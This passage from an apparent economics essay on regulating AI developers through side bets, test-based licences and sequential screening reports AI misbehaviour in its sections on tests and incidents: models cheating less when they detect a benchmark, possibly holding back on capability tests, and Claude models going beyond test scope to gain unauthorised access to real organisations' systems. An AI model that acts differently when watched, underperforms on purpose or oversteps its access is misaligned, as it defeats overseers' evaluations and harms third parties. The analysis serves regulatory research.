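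A side bet can still work when models suspect they are being tested. A model can suspect a test and behave as usual. If suspicion improved the results of safe and dangerous models equally, the gap between them would remain, and the regulator could recalculate the stakes. The bet fails if dangerous models improve more than safe ones, because their results then look alike.

A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it tested one added line in one environment.

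These rates would greatly weaken a bet. Suppose a high-risk model misbehaves in 34% of runs when it does not recognise a test and in 7% when it does, while a low-risk model misbehaves in 5% either way. Under a bet designed for 5% and 34%, a developer that falsely reports "low" loses 40. If the high-risk model recognises the test, the developer loses less than 3. The regulator would need stakes about 15 times as large to restore the deterrent, and it would first have to know that the model behaved differently when tested.

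Larger stakes do not help at all in the extreme case where two developers expect the same test result for different reasons. One may expect a clean result because its model is safe, and the other because its model behaves well only under test. Any bet settled by that test would be worth the same to both, even though they expect very different behaviour after release.

Developers do not yet publish what a regulator would need to correct test results for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three recent models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common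 than the company believes.

It is not obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in a test than in real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI cyber test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that reasons this way might behave worse in a test than in real use. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it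 is in a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the reason was better training or test awareness. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but not if it depends on recognising tests.

Tests of ability are less vulnerable to deception by the model than tests of behaviour. A model may deliberately do badly on a hacking test, but it can't break into a network in 12 out of 12 attempts unless it has the ability. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build their theory on the premise that an AI agent can hide a capability but can't fake one. In one of their examples, more capable models are also better aligned, and a designer can use evaluations to do as well as if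 it knew each model's abilities and aims. If more capable models are worse aligned, the designer can't usefully elicit this information and does best by giving every model the same permissions. For a side bet, success on a dangerous task is therefore strong evidence, while failure might mean that the model is harmless, that it held back, or that the testers did not try hard enough.

### Incidents

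Incidents are closer than tests to what a regulator cares about, but serious ones are rare, are often discovered late and may have several causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

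Betting on a catastrophe requires enormous payments because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a low-risk developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a high-risk one puts it at 0.3%. For a bet to cancel a gain of $40 million, the developer has to receive $20 million if there is no catastrophe and pay almost $20 billion if there is one. Few developers could pay that much.

More frequent events, such as near misses, make better signals. If near misses happen independently at a steady rate, their number in a year follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance equals its mean. An average of different Poisson distributions has a variance above its mean, so it can't be a Poisson distribution. Convex independence therefore holds for any finite list of developers that know their own rates, even if one rate lies between the others.

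Take the earlier case of three developers, where a high-risk one gains 30 by reporting "medium". Suppose the low-, medium- and high-risk developers expect 1, 2 and 3 near misses a year, counted before any safeguard has an effect. If N is the number that occur, the regulator can attach this payment to the report "medium":

30 × (5N − N² − 4).

A developer that expects λ near misses values this bet at −30 × (λ − 2)². The medium-risk developer therefore expects to break even, and the other two each expect to lose 30, which removes the high-risk developer's gain. A developer receives 60 after two or three near misses but pays 120 if there are none, so the bet would reward a medium-risk developer for letting a few happen. The bet would also fail for a developer that did not know its near-miss rate, because its belief would be an average of several Poisson distributions.

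Delays in discovering incidents also weaken the signal. A six-month bet that opened on January 1 would have missed the January incident that Anthropic discovered in August. Suppose only half of all incidents come to light before a bet closes. In the running example, the chances of losing the bet then fall from 10% and 30% to 5% and 15%. The larger of the two necessary stakes rises from 180 to 380, while the smaller stays at 20. The regulator could keep the bet open for longer, since it can decide on safeguards before the bet is settled. But the developer must still exist, and be able to pay, when the bet closes. Anthropic also found the incident through its own search, and a developer with money at stake would have a reason to search less thoroughly.

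The problem of attributing incidents is harder to fix by raising the stakes. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. If a contract counts every incident that involves a developer's model, the developer is also betting on how careful its partners are. If it counts only incidents that were the model's fault, somebody has to decide which incidents those are, and the two sides may end up in court over the decision.

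Incidents can change what a developer believes. In its *System Card* (2026) of September 1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. Neither phrase is a probability, so a regulator could not have used them to set stakes.

### Licences that depend on test evidence

A regulator may not need to know how risky each model is if it can keep the unacceptable ones off the market. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out when payments linked to test evidence can keep those models out without driving acceptable providers away.

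In their model, the regulator charges an entry fee C and offers a menu of licences. Each licence is a rule that sets the highest price a provider may charge for its service, depending on what evidence the tests produce. No licence is worth more than a fixed cap R. A provider's type is the full probability distribution of the evidence that its service generates, which the provider knows and the regulator does not. Write π(Z) for the value of a licence when the evidence turns out to be Z. The menu has to meet two conditions:

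E[π(Z)] ≤ C for every non-compliant provider and every licence π,

E[π(Z)] > C for every compliant provider and at least one licence π.

Under the first condition, non-compliant providers can't expect to recover the fee, so they stay out. Under the second, every compliant provider has a licence that makes entry worthwhile. Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists exactly when the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. "Convex" means that any mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary.

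Convexity is necessary because the expected value of a licence is a probability-weighted average. If every licence is worth at most C under each of two distributions, every licence is also worth at most C under any mixture of them, so the regulator can't admit the mixture while keeping out both distributions. The set must also be closed, because if every licence is worth at most C under each of a sequence of distributions that converge to a limit, the same is true under the limit. Conversely, if the set is closed and convex, a hyperplane separates it from any compliant distribution, as in the proof of full surplus extraction, and the regulator can turn that hyperplane into a licence.

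The condition is often easier to meet than convex independence. In the earlier example, three developers put the chance of failing a laboratory test at 10%, 20% and 30%. A bet on the result could not separate all three, but it can exclude just the high-risk developer. The regulator could charge a fee of 15 for a licence worth 20 if the model passes and nothing if it fails. The low-risk developer expects the licence to be worth 18, the medium-risk one 16 and the high-risk one 14, so only the high-risk developer stays out.

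For a finite list of types, each compliant type's distribution must not be an average of the non-compliant types' distributions. Convex independence guarantees this, but it also requires that no compliant type's distribution be an average of the other compliant types'. Under the weaker condition, the regulator learns less and leaves developers some rent. It cannot tell the first two developers apart, and they keep expected profits of 3 and 1. A developer that thinks its model is equally likely to have a 10% or a 30% chance of failure also enters, because it expects the licence to be worth 16, even though its model may turn out to be non-compliant.

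Licences can also depend on a series of tests. Singh and colleagues let the provider treat its entry fee as a stake and bet on each result in turn. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance requires a model to pass more than 80% of independent tests, and that the provider's stake grows by a fifth after each pass but falls by four-fifths after each failure. If the model's true pass rate is 80%, the expected stake stays the same. At 90%, it grows by 10% per test on average, so a fee of 15 becomes a licence with an expected value of about 39 after ten tests. At 70%, the expected value falls to about 5. The provider chooses how much to bet, and the regulator does not need to know the model's pass rate in advance.

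### Why a checklist breaks the condition

Safety rules usually cover several hazards, and a provider fails if it misses the standard for any one of them. The non-compliant set is then the union of the sets that fail the individual standards. Singh and colleagues point out that a union of convex sets is typically not convex, even though a regulator could enforce each standard on its own.

Suppose that in each trial a laboratory tests a service for both cyber misuse and biological misuse, and that a failure rate of 25% or more on either is unacceptable. A provider has two models:

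| Service | Fails cyber only | Fails biology only | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model B | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Random mixture of A and B | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Neither model is acceptable. But if the provider sends each request to A or B at random, the service fails each test only 20% of the time and satisfies the checklist, even though neither model has improved. A single model with the same failure rates would comply with the rule and produce exactly the same evidence, so the regulator can't license that model and exclude the mixture. Any licence that admitted both would be worth more than the fee for at least one of A and B.

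One remedy is to enlarge the non-compliant set until it is convex, which keeps out every non-compliant provider but also excludes some compliant ones. In this example, the smallest such enlargement covers every service that fails *at least one* of the two tests in 25% or more of trials. The mixture fails one test or the other 40% of the time, so the new rule excludes both it and the single model with the same results. But a model that failed both tests together in 20% of trials, and neither in the rest, would still qualify. The remedy therefore excludes more or fewer compliant providers depending on how failures on different hazards overlap.

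A weighted average of the failure rates also gives the regulator a convex set, as Singh and colleagues note for accuracy across groups. But an average lets a good result on one hazard offset a bad result on another, and a regulator may not want to accept more help with biological weapons in exchange for less help with hacking.

### What the licensing experiments found

In the first of three experiments, Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that mixes models. The regulator prohibited three distributions over the evidence's three possible outcomes, each giving one outcome a 30% chance and the other two 35%. By choosing among these distributions at random, the provider produced each outcome a third of the time. This mixture differed from each prohibited distribution, so a regulator that tested the evidence only against those three granted the provider a licence, while one that also tested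 against all their mixtures did not grant it.

The second experiment used Waterbirds, a standard image set for testing whether a model can tell waterbirds from land birds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by relying on the background. The researchers trained a non-compliant model in the usual way and a compliant one with a method that protects accuracy on the worst-performing group. The entry fee was 15 and the cap was 250. After 300 images used to calibrate the test, the compliant model's licence grew to the cap, while the non-compliant model's never recovered the fee. Most of the difference came from hard images, such as waterbirds on land. The regulator had an advantage here because it defined non-compliance as any mixture of the ordinarily trained model and random guessing. A safety regulator would not usually have the dangerous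 model available when it wrote the rule.

In the third, the regulator required that a simulated model's rates of positive predictions for two groups differ by less than 0.6. Providers bet on their own fairness, and the regulator never had to list the unfair distributions. The rule kept non-compliant providers out, but it also discouraged some compliant ones, because the licence compared one prediction from each group at a time, which overstates the gap. Providers with a gap of 0.5 might stay away, and participation began only when the gap fell to about 0.45. At the simulated rates, a true gap of 0.5 measures 0.58 on average, so a provider at that level has very little to gain from betting.

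These results, which Singh and colleagues averaged over 30 runs, agree with the theory. None of the experiments involved a dangerous capability, a model that recognised it was being tested, or a company deciding how to respond with real money at stake.

### Scoring developers against one another

In Crémer and McLean's auction theorem, the other bidders' reports settle each bidder's side bet, so no test result or incident is needed. Convex independence must then hold for each bidder's beliefs about the others' types, given its own type. If the others report honestly, their reports are as good as an outside signal, so each bidder does best by reporting honestly too. Honest reporting is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that no bidder gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs.

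In the earlier example of two rival developers, a high-risk developer thinks its rival is 60% likely to be high-risk too, while a low-risk developer thinks its rival is 20% likely to be high-risk. The regulator can attach a bet to the report "low" that pays 20 if the rival also reports "low" and charges 80 if the rival reports "high". A low-risk developer breaks even on average. A high-risk developer that lies expects to lose 40 (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 80 = −40), which cancels its gain from avoiding the safeguards.

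Some evidence suggests that developers' risks are correlated. Järviniemi and colleagues found problems similar to those of Mythos 5 in models from other companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview each solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. But publicly known similarities don't help the bet. If public tests show that all the leading models are good at hacking, each developer can predict its rivals' reports from those tests, whatever it privately knows about its own model. The bet works only if a private finding, such as an unexpected failure of a common safeguard, makes a developer think that its rivals have probably found the same thing. The developers must also submit their reports before any of them becomes public.

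Bergemann and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents instead of the companies that build them. The designer does not know each agent's type, meaning what the agent wants and what it can do. The designer asks each agent to report its type and uses a proper scoring rule to score the report by how well it predicts the other agents' reports. The designer then adds a reward that cancels any private gain from departing from the designer's plan. If agents of different types have different beliefs about one another, the designer can bring about any outcome it wants.

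That result assumes rewards are free and unlimited, which may be reasonable if a reward is only a number in a training process. A developer's side bet involves real money, so the result doesn't directly apply to regulation. Bergemann and colleagues present it as a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean, and suggest it might motivate designs that depend less on the details of what agents believe about each other.

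### Collusion

Rivals' reports have a weakness that tests and incidents lack. If both developers in the example always report "low", whatever they know, each wins 20 and avoids the safeguards, while the regulator pays out 40 and learns nothing. Neither has a reason to change, because a developer that reported "high" would have to spend 40 on safeguards. Always reporting "low" is therefore also an equilibrium. Both developers would prefer it to honest reporting, and they could settle into it without a secret agreement.

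Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000) studies two agents that can secretly agree on what to report and how to share the proceeds, even though neither knows the other's type. It finds that the principal can no longer get the full-information outcome without paying the agents for their information. Even a weak correlation between the agents' types is enough to get that outcome if the stakes are high and the agents don't collude. When they do collude, a weak correlation helps the principal little more than no correlation, and the outcome approaches the full-information one only as the correlation becomes almost perfect.

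In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (2006), Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim replied that collusion doesn't leave the principal worse off in a large class of cases with risk-neutral agents. They fix the total that the group receives, so its members can't gain as a group by changing their reports. How that total is divided still depends on who reports what, which gives each member a reason to be honest.

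An illustrative case with three developers shows how this can work. Suppose a low-risk developer thinks it 70% likely that neither rival is high-risk, 20% likely that one is and 10% likely that both are. A high-risk developer puts these chances at 20%, 40% and 40%. These beliefs imply that a third of developers are high-risk, so honest reporting would cost the three of them 40 in safeguards on average. The regulator can fix the industry's total at −40 with the following results, which include the cost of safeguards:

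| "High" reports | Each developer reporting "low" | Each developer reporting "high" | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −13.3 | | −40 |
| One | 186.7 | −413.3 | −40 |
| Two | −280 | 120 | −40 |
| Three | | −13.3 | −40 |

If the others are honest, an honest low-risk developer expects to break even, and a high-risk one expects to lose 40 whether or not it lies. The developers can't raise their total by coordinating. The method fails with only two developers and the earlier beliefs of 60% and 20%, because if the total were fixed and the rent were zero, a high-risk developer would be about 27 ahead if it lied and 40 behind if it told the truth.

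Protecting against collusion raises the largest loss from 80, in the simple bet between two rivals, to 413. Che and Kim also assume, as Laffont and Martimort do, that the agents decide separately whether to accept the contract and collude only on what they do afterwards. Developers that could threaten to refuse together would be in a stronger position, though this advantage would be smaller if refusing meant they could not release their models.

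A smaller group can still cheat the remaining developer. In the table, two low-risk developers could agree to report "high" while the third honestly reports "low". Each of the two would gain 120, even after paying for safeguards it didn't need, and the third would lose 280. Che and Kim extend their result to groups like this only if the principal can offer the outsiders terms that make honest reporting their best choice, and no worse than staying out, whatever the other agents' types are.

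## Settling the bet on the developer's own later reports

A developer keeps learning about its model after it agrees to a contract. Most of its findings never reach a government laboratory or a rival, so a regulator may want to settle a side bet using the developer's own later reports. The developer would first report how likely it thinks various findings are and, after testing, report what it found. Economists call this *sequential screening*. The second report is a much weaker signal for settling the bet than an outside result, because the developer writes it and has a stake in the bet.

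### Two reports from one developer

Courty and Li (2000), in *Sequential Screening*, study a seller whose customers know at first only how likely they are to want a product, and find out later whether they do. Their 1998 working version gives an example with airline tickets. Half of the potential passengers are leisure travellers, who value a ticket at $600. The other half are business travellers, who have an even chance of valuing it at $1,000 and an even chance of not needing it. If the airline waits until everyone knows their plans, its best single price is $600. It then sells 75 tickets for every 100 potential passengers and takes in $45,000. (An extra passenger costs it almost nothing.)

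If it sells in advance, the airline can offer a $600 ticket with no refund and a $1,000 ticket with a full refund. Business travellers choose the refundable ticket because they have only an even chance of flying, so the $600 ticket would leave them $100 worse off on average. Leisure travellers have no reason to prefer the refundable ticket. The airline now takes in $30,000 from leisure travellers and $25,000 from the business travellers who fly. The total of $55,000 is exactly what the flights are worth to the people who take them, so the airline extracts the full surplus without checking anyone's plans.

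Choosing a ticket is a traveler's first report, and claiming a refund or flying is the second. A developer would likewise accept a contract knowing only how likely various findings are, then test its model and privately report the result. The contract would set the safeguards and payments for each pair of reports. Applying Courty and Li's model to AI developers extends their work, but economists have used similar models for regulated firms since the 1980s.

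Danau and Vinella (2015), in *Sequential screening with privately known characteristics of cost distribution*, summarise an early study by Riordan and Sappington (1987) of a firm that runs a monopoly franchise. The firm knows its expected costs when it signs and learns its actual costs later. It keeps a rent because it could exaggerate both. Danau and Vinella also cite Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who found that forecasts for transport projects were largely inaccurate and argued that strategic misrepresentation explains much of the error.

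### Why the loser can change the result

In the running example, a developer that reports "low" receives $20 million if there is no incident and pays $180 million if there is one. Suppose the regulator instead settles this bet on whether the developer later reports finding a particular hazard in its model. Low-risk developers think the hazard is 10% likely and high-risk ones think it is 30% likely, so the odds are the same as before.

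A developer that finds the hazard can now report it and pay 180, or deny it and receive 20. If nothing else depends on the second report, every developer denies the hazard. The bet then pays 20 to anyone who reports "low", and a high-risk developer gains 60 rather than 40 by lying in its first report. Raising the stakes strengthens a bet on an outside signal, but here it makes the problem worse by increasing the reward for denial.

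An incident or a government test settles the bet regardless of what the developer says. A rival's report may be false, but the rival doesn't pay the developer's losses, so it has no direct reason to hide them. When developers settle their own bets, they need a reason outside the bet to make the second report honest. In the airline example, the flight provides that reason, because a business traveller who needs to travel gives up a $1,000 trip by claiming the refund.

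### How much room the second report leaves

For a developer, the safeguard triggered by the second report can serve the same role as the flight. Suppose the regulator requires a safeguard only if the developer reports that the hazard is present. Let V₁ be the safeguard's value to the developer, net of its cost, if the hazard is present, and let V₀ be the same net value if the hazard is absent. Let c be the extra charge for reporting the hazard, where a negative c is a subsidy.

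A developer that has found the hazard reports it only if V₁ − c ≥ 0. One that has found nothing admits this only if V₀ − c ≤ 0. Both are honest when

V₀ ≤ c ≤ V₁.

The room for a bet is therefore V₁ − V₀, the amount by which the developer's own payoff from the safeguard varies with the finding.

If that payoff doesn't vary, no bet on the report works. Suppose the safeguard costs every developer 40 and brings it no private benefit, whatever the tests find. As with the payment for "high" reports in the running example, the regulator must pay exactly 40 to a developer that reports the hazard, because any other sum would lead every developer to give the same answer. With that payment, a developer ends up equally well off after either finding.

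Sometimes no subsidy can make developers with the hazard and developers without it both report honestly. For example, a safeguard might disable an ability that is both dangerous and profitable, costing the developer 50 in lost sales if the hazard is present and only 10 if it is absent. A developer with the hazard would need a subsidy of at least 50 to report it, but any subsidy above 10 would attract false reports from developers without it. The regulator then has to find out about the hazard in some other way.

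Danau and Vinella's model of a regulated firm has the same structure. The firm's unit cost turns out to be either low or high. The firm's second report will be honest only if its profit is higher after a low cost than after a high cost, by an amount between two limits. The lower limit is the cost difference times the output required at the high cost, and the upper limit is the cost difference times the output required at the low cost. If the cost difference is 2 and the firm must produce 100 units at the low cost and 60 at the high one, its profit must be between 120 and 200 higher after a low cost. If it must produce the same amount either way, the two limits are equal, so the regulator can't vary the profit difference to make a bet.

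### A safeguard worth having only if the hazard is present

Suppose a safeguard costs the developer 30, and an unprotected hazard would cost it 50 in lawsuits and lost customers. Installing the safeguard is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to the developer if the hazard is present and −30 if it is absent. The extra charge for reporting the hazard must lie between −30 and 20.

Now suppose there are two initial types of developer, a low-risk type that puts the chance of the hazard at 10% and a high-risk type that puts it at 30%. Let S_L and S_H be their respective *private surpluses*, meaning what each expects to gain, before paying the regulator, if it takes part and installs the safeguard exactly when the hazard is present. To leave neither type a rent, the regulator has to collect, on average, S_L from the low-risk type and S_H from the high-risk type.

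Let the low-risk developer's contract consist of a fee f and an extra charge c if it reports the hazard. Extracting its full surplus requires f + 0.1c = S_L. A high-risk developer that chose this contract would expect to pay f + 0.3c, which is S_L + 0.2c. The contract deters it only if this is at least S_H. Since c can't exceed 20, the condition is

S_H − S_L ≤ 0.2 × 20 = 4.

The high-risk developer's contract must also deter the low-risk one, which pays the extra charge less often. A subsidy for reporting the hazard helps here, because the low-risk developer expects to receive it less often. The largest possible subsidy is 30, so the second condition is

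S_H − S_L ≥ 0.2 × (−30) = −6.

Full extraction is therefore possible only if the high-risk type's private surplus minus that of the low-risk type is between −6 and 4. These limits would not apply to an outside signal with the same probabilities, because the regulator could raise the stakes as far as the developer could pay.

If both models bring in the same revenue, the high-risk developer's surplus is lower by exactly 6, since it is 20 percentage points more likely to spend 30 on the safeguard. Full extraction is then just possible. It remains possible if the riskier model brings in up to 10 more:

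| Extra revenue from the high-risk model | S_H − S_L | Smallest rent with the right safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −11 | Low-risk developer keeps 5 |
| 0 | −6 | None |
| 6 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 4 | None |
| 25 | 19 | High-risk developer keeps 15 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because an ability that makes a model dangerous can also make it valuable to customers.

A safety regulator may not want all of a developer's profit, but the same limits apply to whatever amounts it would collect from each type if it were fully informed. If those amounts are equal, it can charge everyone the same fee, or nothing, and both types will install the safeguard when they find the hazard because it is in their own interest. The regulator needs a bet only if it has to treat the types differently before the tests are finished.

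In the running example it does, because it wants the high-risk developer to adopt safeguards costing 40 based on its first report. Suppose a hazard found in the later tests would call for a separate safeguard, worth 20 or −30 as before. The largest bet on the second report that is fair to a low-risk developer pays the developer 2 if it reports no hazard and charges it 18 if it reports one. A high-risk developer that falsely reported "low" would expect to lose 0.3 × 18 − 0.7 × 2 = 4 on this bet, which cancels only a tenth of its gain from lying.

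Penalties for false statements could allow a larger extra charge, since lies about test results are easier to prove than lies about probabilities. The fine would discourage the developer from lying in the second report, and settling the bet on that report would help discourage it from lying in the first. If a developer that denies a hazard has a chance a of paying a fine F, the largest possible extra charge rises from 20 to 20 + aF. With the European fine of 300 from the earlier example, the original stakes of 20 and 180 would work if the chance of paying it were at least 60%. If the chance were 10%, the largest extra charge would be 50, and the bet would offset only 10 of the 40 that a high-risk developer gains by lying.

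### When knowing the correlation is not enough

A regulator might hope to do better by learning how early signs of danger relate to later findings. *Correlation-Savvy Sellers* (Strausz, 2023) studies a similar question about a seller with a lot of data on its customers. A buyer has a high or low valuation for one good and later learns its valuation for a second. The two valuations are either always the same or always opposite. The seller learns which, but sees neither valuation.

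The seller can then detect some lies at no cost. If the seller knows that the valuations match, it can tell that a buyer who reports "high" and then "low" has lied. But a buyer can avoid detection by telling the same lie in both reports. Strausz proves that the seller can extract the full surplus only if the probability that the valuations match lies between two thresholds.

Suppose a unit of either good is worth 2 to a high-valuation buyer and 1 to a low-valuation buyer, and producing q units costs q²/2. If the second good matters three times as much as the first, Strausz's formulas give thresholds of about 11% and 56%. Even if the first good hardly matters, the seller can extract the full surplus only if the probability is between one third and two thirds.

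The upper threshold exists because a buyer with a high valuation of the first good gains by posing as one with a low valuation if it also values the second good highly. If it values the second good little, its false reports commit it to a large quantity of that good. This risk deters the lie only when opposite valuations of the two goods are likely enough. Below the lower threshold, the risk is so great that the seller has to pay the buyer with a low valuation not to pose as one with a high valuation. In this model, a very reliable early sign makes full extraction impossible, which is bad for a regulator because early signs of danger are most useful to it when they reliably persist.

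### A continuous range of findings

With only two findings, the extra charge in the safeguard example could be anything from −30 to 20. Intermediate findings remove this freedom. Suppose the tests tell the developer exactly what the safeguard is worth to it, and the value s can be anything between −30 and 20. Suppose also that installing the safeguard is the right decision whenever s is above zero. If the regulator charges 5 for installing it, a developer with s = 3 won't install it. If the regulator pays a subsidy of 5, a developer with s = −3 will. Only a charge of zero gives the right decision after every finding. (If the safeguard also benefited the public by some fixed amount, the regulator would have to pay a subsidy of exactly that amount.)

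This is a simple case of a general result. Let y(s) be 1 if the contract requires the safeguard after finding s, and 0 if it doesn't. Let u(s) be what the developer ends up with after its payments. Courty and Li show that the second report is honest if and only if y never falls as s rises and

u(s) = u(s₀) + ∫ y(z) dz,

where the integral runs from the lowest finding s₀ up to s. Once the regulator has decided which findings call for the safeguard, it can choose only the constant u(s₀), which amounts to setting a flat fee.

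If the right decision depends only on the finding, y is the same in every contract. Provided that every finding is possible for every initial type, the contracts on the menu can then differ only in their flat fees, and every developer chooses the lowest. Full extraction therefore fails whenever the surplus that developers expect under these decisions varies with their initial type. (With several hazards, correlation between them can sometimes help.)

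Suppose a low-risk developer thinks s has a 10% chance of being above zero, and a high-risk developer thinks it has a 30% chance. Given the sign of s, both consider all possible values with that sign equally likely. The safeguard is worth 10 on average when it is worth installing, so the low-risk developer expects a surplus of 1 and the high-risk developer expects 3. A flat fee above 1 would drive away the low-risk developer. At a fee of 1, the high-risk developer keeps a rent of 2.

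Beliefs that satisfy convex independence don't solve this problem. Greater differences in beliefs make bets on an outside signal cheaper, but they tend to make matters worse when the bet is settled on the developer's own reports. Courty and Li find that a seller distorts its decisions less when customers' initial knowledge is a poor predictor of what they will later learn. If the high-risk developer in the example thought s had only a 12% chance of being above zero, its rent would be 0.2 instead of 2.

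The regulator can reduce the rent by accepting some wrong decisions. Suppose it changes the contract meant for low-risk developers by adding a charge of 5 for installing the safeguard and lowering the flat fee so that they still break even. A high-risk developer expects to need the safeguard more often, so it now finds this contract less attractive, and its rent falls from 2 to about 1.1. The low-risk developer no longer installs the safeguard when s is between 0 and 5, which costs it only about 0.06 on average.

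A seller interested only in revenue would go much further. If the two types were equally common, the charge would be about 13.3 under Courty and Li's formula. The high-risk developer's rent would fall to about 0.2, but two thirds of the low-risk developers that should install the safeguard would not. A safety regulator that did this would save money by leaving known hazards unprotected, so it would probably do better to let developers keep the rent.

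### Rents on old and new information

The developer's rent depends on how much it knows when it signs. In the last example, suppose the regulator offers the contract only after the tests. A developer that already knows s is zero or less won't pay any fee, so the regulator has to set the fee at zero. The low-risk developer then expects to keep its whole surplus of 1, and the high-risk one expects to keep 3. Signing before the tests reduces these rents to 0 and 2, because the regulator can charge in advance for the average value of what the developer will learn. It can't remove the advantage the high-risk developer already has.

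Eső and Szentes (2007), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction*, make this distinction precise. In their model, each buyer starts with only an estimate of what an object is worth to it, and the seller can let buyers learn more without seeing what they learn. Part of what a buyer learns was predictable from its first estimate. Eső and Szentes isolate the new part by converting the later finding into a percentile of the distribution that the buyer originally expected.

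Suppose the developer's finding is a danger score. A low-risk developer expects a normally distributed score with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, while a high-risk one expects a mean of 60 with the same standard deviation. A score of 60 is at the 98th percentile for the first developer and the 50th for the second. Every type is equally likely to land at any percentile of its own distribution, so the percentile, unlike the score, doesn't depend on the initial type and is new information.

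Eső and Szentes prove that, under their conditions, the seller earns as much as it would if it could see this new part itself. *Dynamic contracting* (Eső and Szentes, 2017) extends the result to many periods, hidden actions and outside signals. If a contract can induce a given set of decisions at all, the agent earns a rent only on what it knew before signing, and nothing on information that is new to it afterwards.

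The result requires a continuous range of initial types, as the safeguard example shows. Suppose the regulator could see the percentile of the safeguard's value. A high-risk developer that posed as low-risk would then get the safeguard only when the safeguard's value was in the top 10% of that developer's own distribution. The safeguard is worth 16.7 on average in those cases, or 1.67 in expectation, so the developer would keep a rent of 0.67 after a fee of 1. If the regulator can't see the percentile, it has to leave the developer a rent of 2. But if the initial probabilities can take every value between 10% and 30%, the developer at the top keeps 2 whether or not the regulator sees the percentile, because each type can imitate others very close to it.

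Ball and Pekkarinen (2024), in *On Regularity and Normalization in Sequential Screening*, point out that the assumptions of the 2007 auction model rule out cases in which every initial type's valuation lies in the same bounded range, as it does in the safeguard example. The 2017 theorem assumes less, but it applies only to decisions that a contract can induce through the agent's reports. Eső and Szentes stress that a principal that could see the new information could generally induce more decisions than one that relies on reports. The developer also has to honour the contract after bad news, since Krähmer and Strausz (2011), in *The Benefits of Sequential Screening*, show that two-stage reporting gains the principal nothing if the agent can withdraw.

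A second report that reveals the true score is not evidence that the first report was honest. In the 2007 model, a buyer that lied about its initial estimate later lies about its percentile too. The two lies cancel out, and the seller infers the buyer's true valuation. Similarly, a high-risk developer that posed as low-risk and then scored 60 would report the 98th percentile instead of the 50th, and so reveal its true score. The regulator would then require the right safeguard, but the developer would already have gained from its first lie.

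These results favour signing contracts early. Eső and Szentes note that if buyers have no private information at the start, the seller can charge each buyer an entry fee equal to that buyer's whole expected profit and then run an efficient auction. A regulator would come closest to this by agreeing terms before the developer begins training a model. The developer would still know more than the regulator about its methods and earlier models, but it wouldn't yet have any test results for the new one. A contract signed at release leaves the developer a rent on everything it has learned by then.

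### Designing what the developer learns

The seller in the 2007 model controls what buyers learn, as when the seller of an oil field decides which tests potential buyers may carry out. Eső and Szentes conclude that the seller should reveal everything it can, and that buyers still earn a rent on what they already know. In *Information Disclosure and Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2020), Daniel Krähmer showed that a principal who designs what the agent learns can remove this rent as well, if the agent's initial beliefs satisfy a spanning condition. The principal can give the agent new information that is useful only in combination with something the principal keeps secret.

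In a simple version, the regulator could use a test that shows the developer a red or a blue light. Before the test, the regulator secretly tosses a coin to decide which colour means that the hazard is present. The developer reports the colour it sees. It can't learn anything about the hazard from the colour alone, because either colour is equally likely whether or not the hazard is present. The regulator knows how the coin landed, so it can work out from the report whether the test found the hazard.

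The original bet of 20 against 180 now works. If a low-risk developer reports the true colour, it has a 10% chance of losing and breaks even on average. If it reports the wrong colour, its chance of losing rises to 90% and it expects to lose 160. A high-risk developer that has posed as low-risk expects to lose 40 if it reports the true colour and 120 if it doesn't, so it does better to report the true colour. The loss of 40 cancels its gain from the first lie.

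Two colours aren't always enough, because a developer that thought the hazard 70% likely could report the wrong colour and produce the same odds as an honest developer that thought it 30% likely. The regulator could prevent this by replacing each colour with a long random code. A developer that saw the code for one finding would have almost no chance of guessing the code for another, so the regulator would notice a false report.

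With such codes, the finding is as good as an outside signal, and the spanning condition becomes convex independence. So it fails, as before, when there are three types but only two possible findings, or when a developer doesn't yet know whether its model is low-risk or high-risk.

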